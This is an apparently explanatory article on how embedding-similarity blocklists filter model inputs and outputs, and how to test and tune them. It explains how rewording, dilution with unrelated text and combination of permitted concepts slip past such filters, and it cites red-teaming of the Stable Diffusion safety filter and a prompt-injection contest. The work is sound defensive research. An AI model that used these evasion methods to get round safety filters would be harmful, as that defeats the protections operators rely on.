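# Embedding-similarity blocklists: testing and strengthening them against rewording, dilution and combination

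## How an embedding-similarity blocklist decides what to block

An embedding-similarity blocklist is a content filter that blocks an input when its meaning is close enough to any concept on a list of banned concepts. Companies use these filters to check what users type into language models and image generators, or what the models produce. Unlike a keyword list, which compares letters, the filter compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It can therefore catch a banned request whose wording appears nowhere on the list. It still misses some banned content, particularly when someone has reworded it, surrounded it with unrelated material, or put it together from concepts that are each permitted.

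### Encoders, embeddings and cosine similarity

The numbers come from an encoder, a trained model that turns a text or an image into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called the input's embedding. Training tends to place the embeddings of inputs with related meanings near each other. For example, "the ferry leaves at noon" should be closer to "boats depart at midday" than to "the oven needs cleaning". Nobody assigns a meaning to each number by hand, and a single number seldom has a meaning that a person could name. WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard*, the manual for one commercial filter of this kind, gives a sample configuration in which an OpenAI encoder produces 1,536 numbers for each text.

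A typical text encoder splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each. It then merges these vectors into one, called a pooled embedding, for instance by averaging them. A ten-word question and a ten-page document both become 1,536 numbers, which makes them easy to compare, but one sentence in the long document contributes only a small part of that document's embedding.

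To compare two embeddings u and v, the filter computes their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing by the lengths means that only the vectors' directions affect the result, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

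### The blocking rule

Call the encoder f, the input x, and the threshold t. The blocklist holds a number of entries c, each of them one banned concept or example sentence that the operator has already turned into an embedding f(c). The rule is then:

block x if the largest value of cos(f(x), f(c)), over all entries c, is at least t.

The gateway vendor API7 gives the same rule in slightly different words in *Semantic Screening Guardrails*, the manual for the filter in its AISIX product. (A gateway is a server between an application and the language models it calls.) AISIX blocks a text when its score reaches the threshold t for at least one banned example, which is the same as requiring the largest score to reach t.

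Suppose a website bans mentions of boats. Its blocklist has two entries, "sailing boat" with the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "car ferry" with the embedding (0, 0.6, 0.8), and its threshold is 0.80. Both entries have length 1, which keeps the sums short. The numbers are invented. A visitor types "a yacht race off the coast", and the encoder returns (2, 2, 1), a vector of length 3. Its dot product with the first entry is 2 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 = 2.8, so the cosine similarity is 2.8 / 3, or 0.93. The other figures follow in the same way:

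| Input | Embedding | Similarity to "sailing boat" | Similarity to "car ferry" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a yacht race off the coast" | (2, 2, 1) | 0.93 | 0.67 | blocked |
| "a recipe for onion soup" | (2, −1, 2) | 0.33 | 0.33 | allowed |

The yacht sentence falls short of the threshold for "car ferry", but this makes no difference because the rule uses only the largest score. Some products offer other ways to combine scores. vLLM's *Signal-Decision Driven Architecture* (2025), which describes software that routes each query to a suitable language model, lists the mean over all phrases as an alternative to the maximum. The mean is a poor choice for a blocklist because adding a banned phrase can let through a sentence that was previously blocked. The yacht sentence would have a mean score of exactly 0.80, but a third entry with a similarity of 0.60 would lower the mean to 0.73 and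 let the sentence through.

When an input's score is its largest similarity to any entry on the list, adding an entry can raise that score or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. After each addition, the list still blocks everything it blocked before and may block more inputs, both banned and permitted.

Vendors' terminology causes confusion in practice. WSO2 describes a high threshold as "stricter", but because a high threshold requires a closer match, the blocklist blocks less. In its *AI Semantic Prompt Guard Policy*, the gateway maker Kong reports distance instead of similarity, so a score of 0.12 in its error messages means a very close match.

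### Keyword lists and full-input classifiers

A keyword list matches strings. The filter in MuleSoft's *Regex Prompt Guard Policy*, for example, blocks a request when its text matches one of a set of patterns. A pattern for "boat" finds every "boat" but misses "yacht", and unless it is written carefully, it also matches "boater", a straw hat. In *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, a study of filters for a Japanese export-control chatbot, Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi (2026) describe such lists as fast and transparent. They say the lists raise few false alarms but miss a lot, because synonyms and spelling variants get past them.

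A full-input classifier is a model trained on complete inputs that people have labelled permitted or banned. It may read a pooled embedding or every token. A blocklist holds examples of what is banned, and permitted inputs affect it only through the choice of threshold. Because a classifier trains on both permitted and banned inputs, it can learn that "boat for sale" is banned and "boat in a museum" is permitted, if the labels make that distinction consistently. However, the operator must supply those labels first, and *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) points out that a classifier cannot take on a new concept without retraining.

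Microsoft sells all three approaches within one moderation service. In Microsoft's *Custom categories*, the plain blocklist matches exact text only. The "standard" custom category is a classifier. The customer uploads at least 50 examples of the banned category, preferably along with permitted ones, and training can take several hours. The "rapid" category sits between these two. It is meant for ongoing incidents and combines a search over embeddings with a lightweight classifier. According to Microsoft's *Use the custom categories (rapid) API (preview)*, the service can start detecting similar content from a few examples. Because the rapid category also uses a classifier, its performance would not show how well the similarity rule performs alone.

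The blocklist's best feature is probably how quickly it can be changed. Adding an entry means running the encoder once on a new phrase and storing the result. Checking an input also takes little computation. The operator computes the entries' embeddings in advance, so each new input needs one pass through the encoder and one dot product per entry. With 1,000 entries of 1,536 numbers each, the dot products take about 1.5 million multiplications, which an ordinary processor finishes almost at once. Rzepka and colleagues note that search libraries can go through thousands of stored embeddings in under a millisecond. The encoder pass usually takes most of the computation, and it makes the method more expensive to run than a keyword list, particularly when the encoder runs on another company's server.

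The remaining attraction is that the filter catches some paraphrases. How many depends heavily on the encoder and on how far the paraphrase strays.

### Rewording, dilution and combination

Rewording means expressing a banned concept in other words. On the website that bans boats, "the vessel came into harbour" is a rewording. The filter works as intended if the encoder places this sentence near "sailing boat", but the encoder may place it nearer to shipping law or blood vessels. A translation is also a rewording, and Kong lists as a known limitation of its filter that the same prompt can score differently in different languages and fall short of the threshold.

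Dilution means lowering an input's similarity to an entry by adding unrelated material. A distractor is added material that has this effect or pulls the embedding towards a permitted topic. For example, the onion soup recipe could be added after the yacht sentence. If the encoder simply averaged the two embeddings, which is a simplification of what real encoders do, the combined text would have the vector (2, 0.5, 1.5). Its similarity would be 0.75 to "sailing boat" and 0.59 to "car ferry". Both are below 0.80, so the filter would allow the text even though it contains, word for word, a sentence it would block on its own. Dilution can also happen unintentionally, as when a long conversation contains one banned line. API7 explains that AISIX scores each message separately because unrelated history could dilute the score of a short violation.

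Combination is banned meaning that arises from several concepts, each permitted alone. The boat website has no reason to list planks, masts or lakes, since planks are also used for shelves and masts for radio aerials, yet a sentence about a man afloat on a lake between some planks and a mast describes a boat. That example is also partly rewording, so a policy that bans a conjunction is a clearer case. If the website instead allowed dogs and boats but banned dogs on boats, an entry for "dog" or "boat" would block permitted inputs. An entry for "a dog on a boat" would avoid this only if the encoder placed banned sentences clearly closer to the entry than ordinary sentences about boats or dogs. Otherwise, no threshold would separate the banned sentences from the permitted ones.

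### Recall, false positive rate and AUC

Recall is the share of banned inputs that a filter blocks, and the false positive rate is the share of permitted inputs that it blocks. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduces one, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

AUC summarises the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen banned input scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. If three banned inputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three permitted ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the banned input scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. With the threshold at 0.65, recall is two thirds and the false positive rate is zero. To catch the last banned input, the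 operator has to lower the threshold to 0.4, which also blocks one of the three permitted inputs. AUC is useful for comparing encoders or scoring methods, but an operator has to run the filter at one threshold, and a filter with a high AUC can still have poor recall at a false positive rate that users would tolerate.

A given false positive rate does more harm when banned inputs are rarer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are banned. A filter with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate blocks 80 of the banned inputs and 495 of the 9,900 permitted ones, so 86% of the inputs it blocks are false positives.

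A small test in API7's *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails* illustrates both rates. On 1 September 2026, API7 ran 250 test inputs in English and Chinese through five encoders, against lists of four entries for each of five policies: weapons, illicit drugs, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), disclosure of personal data, and mentions of competitors. The English inputs included 75 banned ones, 15 each of five types, and 40 permitted ones, 25 of them on related topics. For each encoder, API7 chose the lowest threshold that blocked no more than 5% of the permitted inputs, or two of the 40.

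At those thresholds, every encoder caught all 15 close paraphrases. They caught far fewer inputs that pursued the same aim in unrelated words. Four of the five encoders caught between 13% and 40% of these, and Google's gemini-embedding-001 caught 73%. WSO2 advertises that its filter can block prompts that share a denied phrase's meaning "even if they use completely different words". API7's figures suggest that this is possible, but that most of the encoders tested miss the majority of such prompts.

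The test also shows how much recall depends on the wording of the test inputs. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, recall was 100% on close paraphrases, 20% on the unrelated wordings, and 47% over all 75 banned inputs. A vendor could have reported any of the three as the filter's recall. API7 published the unflattering figures about its own product, which is a reason to take the pattern seriously, but the exact values are uncertain because the samples are small. In a group of 15 inputs, a single input changes the figure by almost seven points, and a filter that blocks two of 40 permitted inputs might well block a tenth of a larger sample. API7 also warns that the values do not carry over to other traffic.

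### Where such filters run

Most current products that document the similarity rule are gateways. AISIX, Kong and WSO2 each let an operator list both denied and allowed examples. With an allowed list, the gateway blocks anything that resembles none of the examples. *Semantic Prompt Guard Policy for OpenAI embedding provider with Azure AI Search* (2026) describes a similarity filter that MuleSoft added alongside its pattern matcher. Cloud APIM's *Semantic contains* covers a version with a small encoder that runs locally, so no text leaves the operator's machines for the comparison. The safety filter that ships with the image generator Stable Diffusion uses the same principle to compare pictures with banned concepts.

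Other systems use embedding similarity as one component among several. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for controlling chatbot behaviour, uses embedding search in its guardrails process. According to NVIDIA's *Embedding Search Providers*, it defaults to a small encoder called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and an exact search, with no threshold unless the builder sets one. vLLM Semantic Router's *Jailbreak 防护* ("Jailbreak Protection") describes a fine-tuned classifier for single messages and an embedding comparison for conversations that drift towards a violation over several turns.

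Two gateways that apply the same formula can still produce different results for the same conversation because they embed different text. By default, Kong embeds only the user's latest message. AISIX embeds up to eight user messages, newest first, and scores each one separately. WSO2 embeds the entire request as one string unless the operator specifies which field holds the prompt, so by default it is more exposed to dilution than the other two.

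API7 advises pairing an embedding-similarity blocklist with a keyword filter and a dedicated moderation service, and Kong tells operators to combine it with other controls. Software faults also matter. Kong fixed guardrail plugins that had failed to extract the prompt from requests in one of OpenAI's formats, according to the release notes of 15 September 2026 in its *AI Semantic Prompt Guard*.

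## Choosing the entries, the encoder and the thresholds

To set up an embedding-similarity blocklist, an operator turns the policy into entries, picks an encoder, collects permitted and banned inputs for validation, and sets the thresholds. The thresholds come last because they depend on everything else. Changing the encoder makes all of them obsolete, and rewriting an entry makes that entry's threshold obsolete.

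### Turning the policy into entries

The policy's own wording usually makes a poor entry. "Users must not discuss boats" is probably closer to other rules about users than to a sentence about a yacht. Entries should look like the inputs the filter will receive, so the operator has to list what the policy covers and write at least one entry for each item. The website that bans talk of boats might need separate entries for ferries, canoes and boat hire, because a single entry for "boat" could be too far from some of them.

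An entry can be a word, a short phrase or a full sentence. Stable Diffusion's safety filter uses words and short phrases. Its developers released the code without documentation, and Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked out the design from it in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022). The filter embeds each generated picture with CLIP, an OpenAI model that places images and captions in the same vector space. It then compares the picture with 17 entries, mostly single words, all about sex or nudity.

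Some of these entries match more than they should. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced his name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman". Every blocked picture they show was too close to the entry "nsfw", and some were also close to "uncensored" and "18+". People use these terms to label content rather than to describe what a picture shows, which may be why they match pictures with nothing explicit in them.

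Single words cause similar trouble in text. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026), which proposes a safety method for image generators, gives the example of a prompt about a man licking a woman's hair. The word "licking" alone makes an explicit entry its nearest match. The proposed method scores a prompt on several of its nearest entries together, which correctly lets this one pass. A blocklist could similarly average an input's three highest similarities. Unlike the mean over the whole list, this average cannot fall when the operator adds an entry to a list that already has three. However, each banned concept would then need about three entries, because one close match could no longer trigger a block by itself.

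Full sentences give the encoder more context than single words. "The ferry to Calais was late" is less likely than "ferry" to match a review of Bryan Ferry's records, but it may match complaints about trains because it is also about Calais and lateness. Sentence entries should therefore be short and leave out any detail that the policy does not ban. The better choice between words and sentences may depend on the policy, and an operator can test both on the same validation inputs.

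The operator should keep the text of each entry alongside its embedding. Stable Diffusion's developers released only the embeddings, to spare users the explicit wording, so people who built on the filter could not check what it covered. The operator also needs the text to re-embed the list with a new encoder.

### Choosing the encoder

The meaning of a cosine similarity of 0.8 depends on the encoder. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, ran six common encoders on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the table, ranking agreement is the Spearman correlation between the encoder's scores and the human ratings, which is 1 when both put the pairs in the same order. Precision is the share of pairs the encoder scored at least 0.8 that people also rated at least 0.8.

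| Encoder | Ranking agreement | Pairs scoring at least 0.8 | Precision at 0.8 | Precision at 0.8 after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.861 | 26.1% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 26.9% | 63.9% | 85.0% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% | 84.7% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% |

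The encoders rank the pairs about equally well. e5-base, which ranks them best, gives more than four fifths of the pairs a score of at least 0.8. Pairs that score close to 0.8 have an average human rating of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another.

A training setting called the temperature is part of the reason some encoders give unrelated texts high similarity scores. Many encoders learn by picking out a text's true match from a group of candidates. Training divides each candidate's similarity by the temperature and compares the exponentials of the results. At a temperature of 0.01, a lead of 0.1 makes the true match e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as a rival. Once an encoder gives true matches 0.85 and unrelated texts 0.75, training therefore does little to push the unrelated texts towards 0. In *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a discussion on the model-sharing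 site Hugging Face, a developer of E5 says this temperature is why its scores lie between about 0.7 and 1. The model page *bge base en* gives the same explanation for a range of about 0.6 to 1 and advises users to choose a threshold from their own data.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show that cosine similarity is not unique in some linear models, so a model can work well while its cosines mean very little. Suppose a model predicts whether a customer will like a film from the dot product of a customer vector and a film vector. Doubling the first number in every film vector and halving the first number in every customer vector leaves all the predictions unchanged, but it raises the cosine similarity of two films at (1, 1) and (1, −1) from 0 to 0.6. This result does not carry over directly to text encoders that train on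 cosine similarity itself, because the same rescaling would change their training scores.

A threshold chosen for one encoder can make a filter useless with another. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) studies semantic caches, which reuse a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one, much as a blocklist blocks text that is similar enough to an entry. With a MiniLM encoder, the similarity of random pairs of questions averages about 0, and the study uses a threshold of 0.55. With gte-base, random pairs average between 0.69 and 0.76, so nearly every question matches every other at 0.55, and a blocklist with that threshold would block almost all its traffic. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) found a similar problem with program code, where the thresholds that suited different encoders varied by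 a factor of 1.73.

The caching study converts its threshold between encoders by matching medians. Its MiniLM threshold of 0.55 is roughly the median similarity between a question and its nearest neighbour, and the corresponding median under gte-base is 0.85. This method gives an operator a sensible starting point after a change of encoder but, as the study points out, doesn't show that either threshold was right.

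Tacheny's remedy is to fit a curve for each encoder that converts cosines into human ratings. The simplest is

g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)),

where s is the cosine, and a and b are the values that fit the rated pairs best. With this curve, a threshold of 0.8 has a precision between 80% and 85% for all six encoders, as the last column of the table shows. The curve always rises, so it never changes the order of two scores. A calibrated blocklist therefore has exactly the same AUC as before, and any decision it makes was already available at some raw threshold. Calibration makes thresholds easier to read and to carry over, but it does not make the filter better at telling banned inputs from permitted ones.

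The calibrated values no longer matched human ratings on two other collections of sentences, which people had rated under different instructions. Even a value that matches human ratings measures how similar two sentences are, not the probability that one of them breaks a policy. The curve above also flattens near the top. None of Tacheny's calibrated test scores reached 0.9, so a blocklist with a calibrated threshold of 0.9 might block nothing.

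The best encoder for a blocklist is the one that most reliably ranks the operator's own banned inputs above the permitted ones, whatever range its scores fall in. The operator can compare candidates by AUC and by recall at a tolerable false positive rate. Even encoders that do equally well overall will disagree on particular inputs. In Tacheny's tests, any two encoders disagreed about which of two sentence pairs was more similar in 8.0% to 14.8% of comparisons.

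### Collecting validation inputs

The permitted validation inputs should come from real traffic if possible, with extra ones on topics close to the banned concepts. The banned inputs should vary in wording and length. The operator should set some of both aside for a final check, because a threshold will look better on the inputs used to choose it than on new ones.

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) report such a check in *LLMail-Inject*, which describes a public contest to trick an email assistant. They calibrated their detectors on 300 synthetic emails and an earlier test set, aiming for a false positive rate below 5%. They then tried the same settings on 1,000 real emails from the energy company Enron, which were much longer and less tidy. The four detectors they tested flagged 0%, 4.0%, 5.0% and 5.7% of these. Blocking every email that any detector flagged raised the rate to 10%.

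False positives from separate entries add up in the same way. If each of 200 entries blocks a different 0.1% of permitted inputs, the whole list blocks 20% of them. An operator who checks entries one at a time could approve all 200 and still have an unusable filter.

Verifying a low false positive rate takes many inputs. If a filter blocks none of n permitted inputs, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its true false positive rate is about 3/n. Blocking none of 300 permitted inputs is therefore compatible with a rate of 1%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 with none blocked.

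The rarer banned inputs are, the lower the false positive rate must be. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are banned, a tenth of the share in the earlier example. A filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate then makes 90 correct blocks and 999 false ones (1% of the 99,900 permitted inputs), so only 8% of its blocks are correct. For half the blocks to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.09%. The 999 false blocks might be acceptable if a block only sends the input to a slower, more accurate check, but not if it suspends the user's account.

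This problem doesn't show up on a validation set with equal numbers of banned and permitted inputs. On 1,000 of each, the same filter makes 900 correct blocks and 10 false ones, so 99% of its blocks are correct. The F-score, a common summary of precision and recall, is 0.94 on the balanced set and 0.15 on the live traffic. *MeanCache* (2024), another study of semantic caches, reports 0.78 as the best threshold for one encoder because it gave the highest F-score, 0.88, on validation data. An operator who tunes a blocklist this way should first weight the validation inputs to match live traffic.

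### Why one threshold rarely suits every entry

Setting a separate threshold for each entry can be more accurate than the simplest approach, which is to use the lowest single threshold that keeps false positives within the limit. This is because ordinary inputs resemble some entries more closely than others. Suppose that banned inputs about sailing score at least 0.70 against "sailing boat", and permitted inputs score at most 0.62. Against "car ferry", banned inputs score at least 0.86, and permitted car adverts score up to 0.79. A shared threshold of 0.70 would block some of the adverts, and one of 0.80 would miss some of the banned sailing inputs. Thresholds of 0.66 for "sailing boat" and 0.82 for "car ferry" would classify all these inputs correctly.

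Stable Diffusion's filter has a separate threshold for each entry, between 0.18 and 0.22. These values are so low because CLIP's similarities between pictures and words run lower than similarities between two texts. When a picture also matches any of three further entries, which describe children, the filter lowers the 17 thresholds by 0.01. (The pseudocode in Rando and colleagues' paper has this adjustment the wrong way round.)

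Separate thresholds cannot help when the scores for a single entry overlap. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) gives the argument for caches, and it works equally well for blocklists. Take an entry c, a banned input b and a permitted input p, and suppose that

cos(f(p), f(c)) ≥ cos(f(b), f(c)).

Any threshold low enough to block b then also blocks p. The paper notes that such overlaps are common in caches, because adding a condition to a question can change the right answer while barely changing the embedding. The blocklist's operator can try a different entry or encoder, or add a filter that relies on more than similarity to the entry.

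### The conformal blocklist

Abdelnabi and colleagues propose a way to set each entry's threshold automatically. They call it a conformal blocklist, after conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that use past errors to give guarantees about new cases. They used it in the second phase of their contest to stop people from resubmitting slightly reworded attacks from the first phase.

The method works with distance, for instance 1 minus the cosine similarity. For each blocked sentence s:

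1. A language model writes k paraphrases of s. The contest used GPT-4o mini.
2. An encoder, in this case OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, embeds them, and the operator records each one's distance from s.
3. The operator chooses α, the share of paraphrases that the filter may miss. The threshold for s is the m-th smallest distance, where m is (1 − α)(k + 1) rounded up.
4. The filter blocks a new sentence if its distance from any blocked sentence is no greater than that sentence's threshold.

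The last step in the paper's appendix is backwards. As printed, the rule blocks a sentence when the distance is at least the threshold, which would let exact copies through and block unrelated text. The direction is correct where the appendix introduces ordinary blocklists. The appendix also gives the contest's setting as α = 1 with the largest distance as the threshold, but by its own formula the largest distance goes with α = 1/(k + 1). It is also easy to confuse similarity and distance in code. Testing that the filter blocks the exact text of every entry will catch this mistake.

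If k is 99 and α is 0.05, then m is 0.95 × 100 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th-smallest distance. This corresponds to the fifth-lowest of the 99 similarities, and the filter blocks anything with that similarity or higher. Suppose the same language model writes one more paraphrase. If all 100 come from the same distribution, the new one is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the similarity ranking. The filter misses it only if it ranks among the five lowest, which happens at most 5% of the time.

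The 5% is an average over many possible sets of 99 paraphrases, so a particular entry can miss more. If there are no ties, an entry's true miss rate has a standard deviation of about two percentage points, and roughly one entry in eleven will miss more than 8%. With 999 paraphrases and the 50th-lowest similarity, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points. The guarantee also covers only one paraphrase at a time. At a true miss rate of 5%, the chance that at least one of 14 new paraphrases gets through is 51%.

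A more serious limitation is that people might not write like GPT-4o mini. If the fifth-lowest similarity was 0.70 and someone rewrote the sentence more freely, half of their versions might score below 0.70, and the filter would miss them. The guarantee would still hold for the machine's paraphrases, but not for this person's, because too many of theirs fall at the bottom of the ranking. Abdelnabi and colleagues state this limit and claim no protection against adaptive attackers. API7's test found the same kind of gap between close paraphrases and unrelated wordings.

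A guarantee can also cover the wrong property. *Many Steps into One* (2026) rebuilt vCache, a semantic cache that learns a threshold for each stored question from whether the stored answer agrees with a fresh one. The fresh answers were right only 8% to 38% of the time, so two answers could agree and both be wrong. A conformal blocklist likewise depends on its paraphrases keeping the banned meaning. The contest's setting is especially sensitive to this because the most distant paraphrase fixes the threshold, so one off-topic paraphrase from the language model may cause an entry to block ordinary text.

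The method does not limit false positives, because it does not use permitted inputs. The contest does not show how often the blocklist causes false positives either. Its organisers left the blocklist out of the Enron check, and they changed several other defences at the same time, so the blocklist's separate effect is unknown. The paraphraser also failed on some sentences, and for those the organisers used a single threshold computed from all the other sentences' distances.

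An operator can still use the method to find one of two bounds on an entry's similarity threshold. The paraphrases give the highest threshold that catches enough rewordings of the entry, and the permitted validation inputs give the lowest one that keeps the entry's false positives within its share of the limit. If the first is at least as high as the second, any threshold between them meets both requirements. Otherwise, none does, and the operator has to rewrite the entry, change the encoder or cover that part of the policy with another kind of filter.

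## Testing against rewording

A rewording test measures how much recall a filter loses when people reword banned inputs. The tester writes several versions of each banned input and runs them all through the filter at the threshold it will use in practice. Each version is paired with a permitted input that differs only in the banned part, so the tester can tell whether the filter is responding to the banned concept or to the rest of the sentence.

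### Building the test

For the website that bans mentions of boats, one set might look like this:

| Version | Banned input | Permitted twin |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "She painted the old boat at the weekend." | "She painted the old bike at the weekend." |
| Synonym | "She painted the old vessel at the weekend." | "She painted the old bicycle at the weekend." |
| Paraphrase | "Her Saturday went on a new coat of paint for the thing she sails in." | "Her Saturday went on a new coat of paint for the thing she cycles on." |
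| Translation | "Elle a repeint le vieux bateau ce week-end." | "Elle a repeint le vieux vélo ce week-end." |

The explicit version uses the entry's own word, and its recall is the baseline for the other versions. The tester should report recall separately for each.

The twins help to explain why a filter fails. Suppose three banned sentences, about a harbour, a holiday and a garage, score 0.78, 0.60 and 0.45, and their twins score 0.72, 0.53 and 0.40. Each banned sentence scores higher than its own twin. But when each banned sentence is compared with all three twins, it scores higher in only six of the nine comparisons, so the AUC is 0.67. Mentioning a boat raises the score every time, but the rest of the sentence affects it more, so no single threshold separates the two groups. If banned sentences often scored lower than their own twins, the encoder would barely be distinguishing a boat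 from a bike, and the operator would probably need another encoder or a better entry.

Because the versions share an original, the tester can also compare them input by input. Suppose the filter blocks 170 of 200 explicit inputs and 150 of their synonym versions, with 28 inputs blocked only in the explicit version and 8 only in the synonym version. McNemar's test, which counts only the inputs whose verdict changed, gives (28 − 8)² / (28 + 8) = 11.1. If synonyms made no difference, a value this large would occur less than once in 1,000 tests.

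A language model can write most of the rewordings, but someone has to check them, because a paraphrase that has lost the banned meaning counts as a miss even though the filter was right to allow it. In *PTEB* (Frank and Afli, 2025), a benchmark that paraphrases the test data for text encoders, people rated how similar machine paraphrases in eight languages were to the originals. The average was 4.05 on a scale from 0 to 5, but 13% of the Hausa paraphrases scored 0, and 16% of the French ones fell below the acceptable level of 3. Offensive text may be even harder to paraphrase faithfully. In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe a moderation classifier for Singapore that got worse when they trained it on machine translations of local comments into Malay and Tamil. They suspect that the language model had toned down the toxic comments or misunderstood their context.

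Language models also refuse some requests. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, used GPT-5.4 to rewrite prompts for image generators in five English dialects, and kept only the banned prompts that the model translated into all five. This makes the dialects comparable, but it may remove the worst prompts, which a model is most likely to refuse. To check that the rewrites kept their meaning, they had a different model translate them back into standard English, and found negligible differences in toxicity and content between the results and the originals.

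They also report the CLIP similarity between originals and rewrites, but only as supporting evidence. A tester should not use such a score to filter rewordings, because discarding those with low similarity would remove the ones an embedding-similarity blocklist is most likely to miss.

The permitted twins need the same care. *Sentence Smith* (2025), a method for testing encoders, offers a way to produce them automatically. It converts a sentence into a graph of its meaning, changes one part of the graph, and generates a new sentence that keeps as much of the original wording as possible. A second model then checks that the meaning has changed as intended.

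If the operator adds the missed rewordings to the blocklist, the next test needs new ones. The operator should also set up the filter without using some of the banned concepts. *SafeGuider* (2025), which proposes another filter for image generators, similarly reports results separately for familiar and unfamiliar attacks.

### Why the subject matter can outweigh the banned word

Suppose an encoder adds up one vector per word, and that the vectors for the words in each sentence have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A ten-word sentence then has a vector of length √10. If one word is "boat" and the other nine are unrelated to boats, the sentence's similarity to the entry "boat" is 1/√10, or 0.32. A permitted ten-word sentence about the seaside might contain four words, such as "pier" and "tide", that each have a similarity of 0.4 to the entry, and six that have none. Its similarity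 is 4 × 0.4/√10, or 0.51, which is higher than that of the sentence containing "boat" itself.

In real encoders, each word's vector also depends on the words around it. However, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a similar problem in CLIP's text encoder in *AEIOU*. Two captions about a woman on a beach, identical except for the word "naked", have pooled embeddings that stay close together. When they plotted the pooled embeddings of more than 35,000 prompts, the banned and permitted groups overlapped considerably.

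A two-dimensional plot can show overlap where there is none in the full space, so this is weak evidence by itself. Wang and colleagues also examined CLIP's attention heads, which each gather different information from the prompt. Some heads clearly separated banned prompts from permitted ones, while others hardly did. CLIP merges their outputs into one embedding, which mixes the signal about the banned word with everything else in the prompt. This suggests that CLIP encodes the banned word, but that comparing pooled embeddings makes poor use of that information.

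Negation can cause similar trouble. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using the SONAR encoder and a long sentence saying that research funding "may" be available. Changing "may" to "may very well" gave a similarity of 0.96 between the two versions. When one version was negative instead, the similarity was higher, at 0.98. This is a single example, but a policy that bans advice to take a drug and permits advice against taking it depends on detecting this kind of difference.

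### How Latent Guard compares a prompt with an entry

Latent Guard, a filter for image-generator prompts, keeps the blocklist but replaces the general-purpose comparison with a trained one. To train and test it, Liu and colleagues built CoPro, a dataset of 723 harmful concepts and 226,104 prompts. A language model wrote the concepts, then wrote 56,526 prompts of up to 20 words, each containing the exact wording of one concept. Each of these prompts also has a synonym version, a safe version, and an "adversarial" version that replaces the concept with a computer-optimised string of text. Liu and colleagues trained the filter on 578 of the concepts and kept the other 145 to test it on blocklist entries it had not seen.

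A rewording test needs safe prompts that differ from the unsafe ones only in the banned part, and CoPro's safe versions don't quite meet that standard. The paper's example does, changing "a man gets murdered" to "a man gets kissed". But the language model was told to write a "very positive" statement, so many pairs may also differ in tone. A filter could do well on CoPro partly by telling cheerful prompts from grim ones, which would not help it recognize that a prompt about a funeral is permitted.

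Latent Guard passes both the entry and the prompt through CLIP's text encoder, which it leaves unchanged, and keeps a vector for every token. A small trained layer then weights the prompt's tokens by their relevance to the entry, a technique called cross-attention. The layer turns the entry into a query vector q, and each prompt token j into a key vector k_j and a value vector v_j. An entry with several tokens has several queries. The weight of token j is

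w_j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q · k_i / √d),

where d is how many numbers q contains. The weighted sum of the value vectors replaces the prompt's pooled embedding. Latent Guard does this 16 times in parallel, with different trained settings, and merges the results.

For example, if the entry is "boat" and the prompt has three tokens, "family", "hires" and "canoe", with q · k_j / √d values of 0, 1 and 4, the weights are 1.7%, 4.7% and 93.6%. A plain average would give each token a third. The prompt's new embedding therefore comes almost entirely from "canoe". The filter then compares it with a transformed embedding of the entry by cosine similarity, and blocks the prompt if any entry is close enough.

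This makes checking slower, because the layer has to run once per entry to give the prompt a different embedding for each. Liu and colleagues report about 1 millisecond for 578 entries on a graphics processor, not counting the encoder. Wang and colleagues measured 168 milliseconds per prompt in their own tests, so operators should time it on their own equipment.

Training uses batches of 64 entries, each with a banned prompt and its safe version. It raises each entry's similarity to its own banned prompt relative to the other 127 prompts in the batch (the other 63 banned prompts and all 64 safe ones). An entry's own safe version is especially useful because it usually shares the banned prompt's subject, so the layer has to rely on the banned part to tell them apart.

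### What Latent Guard's tests found

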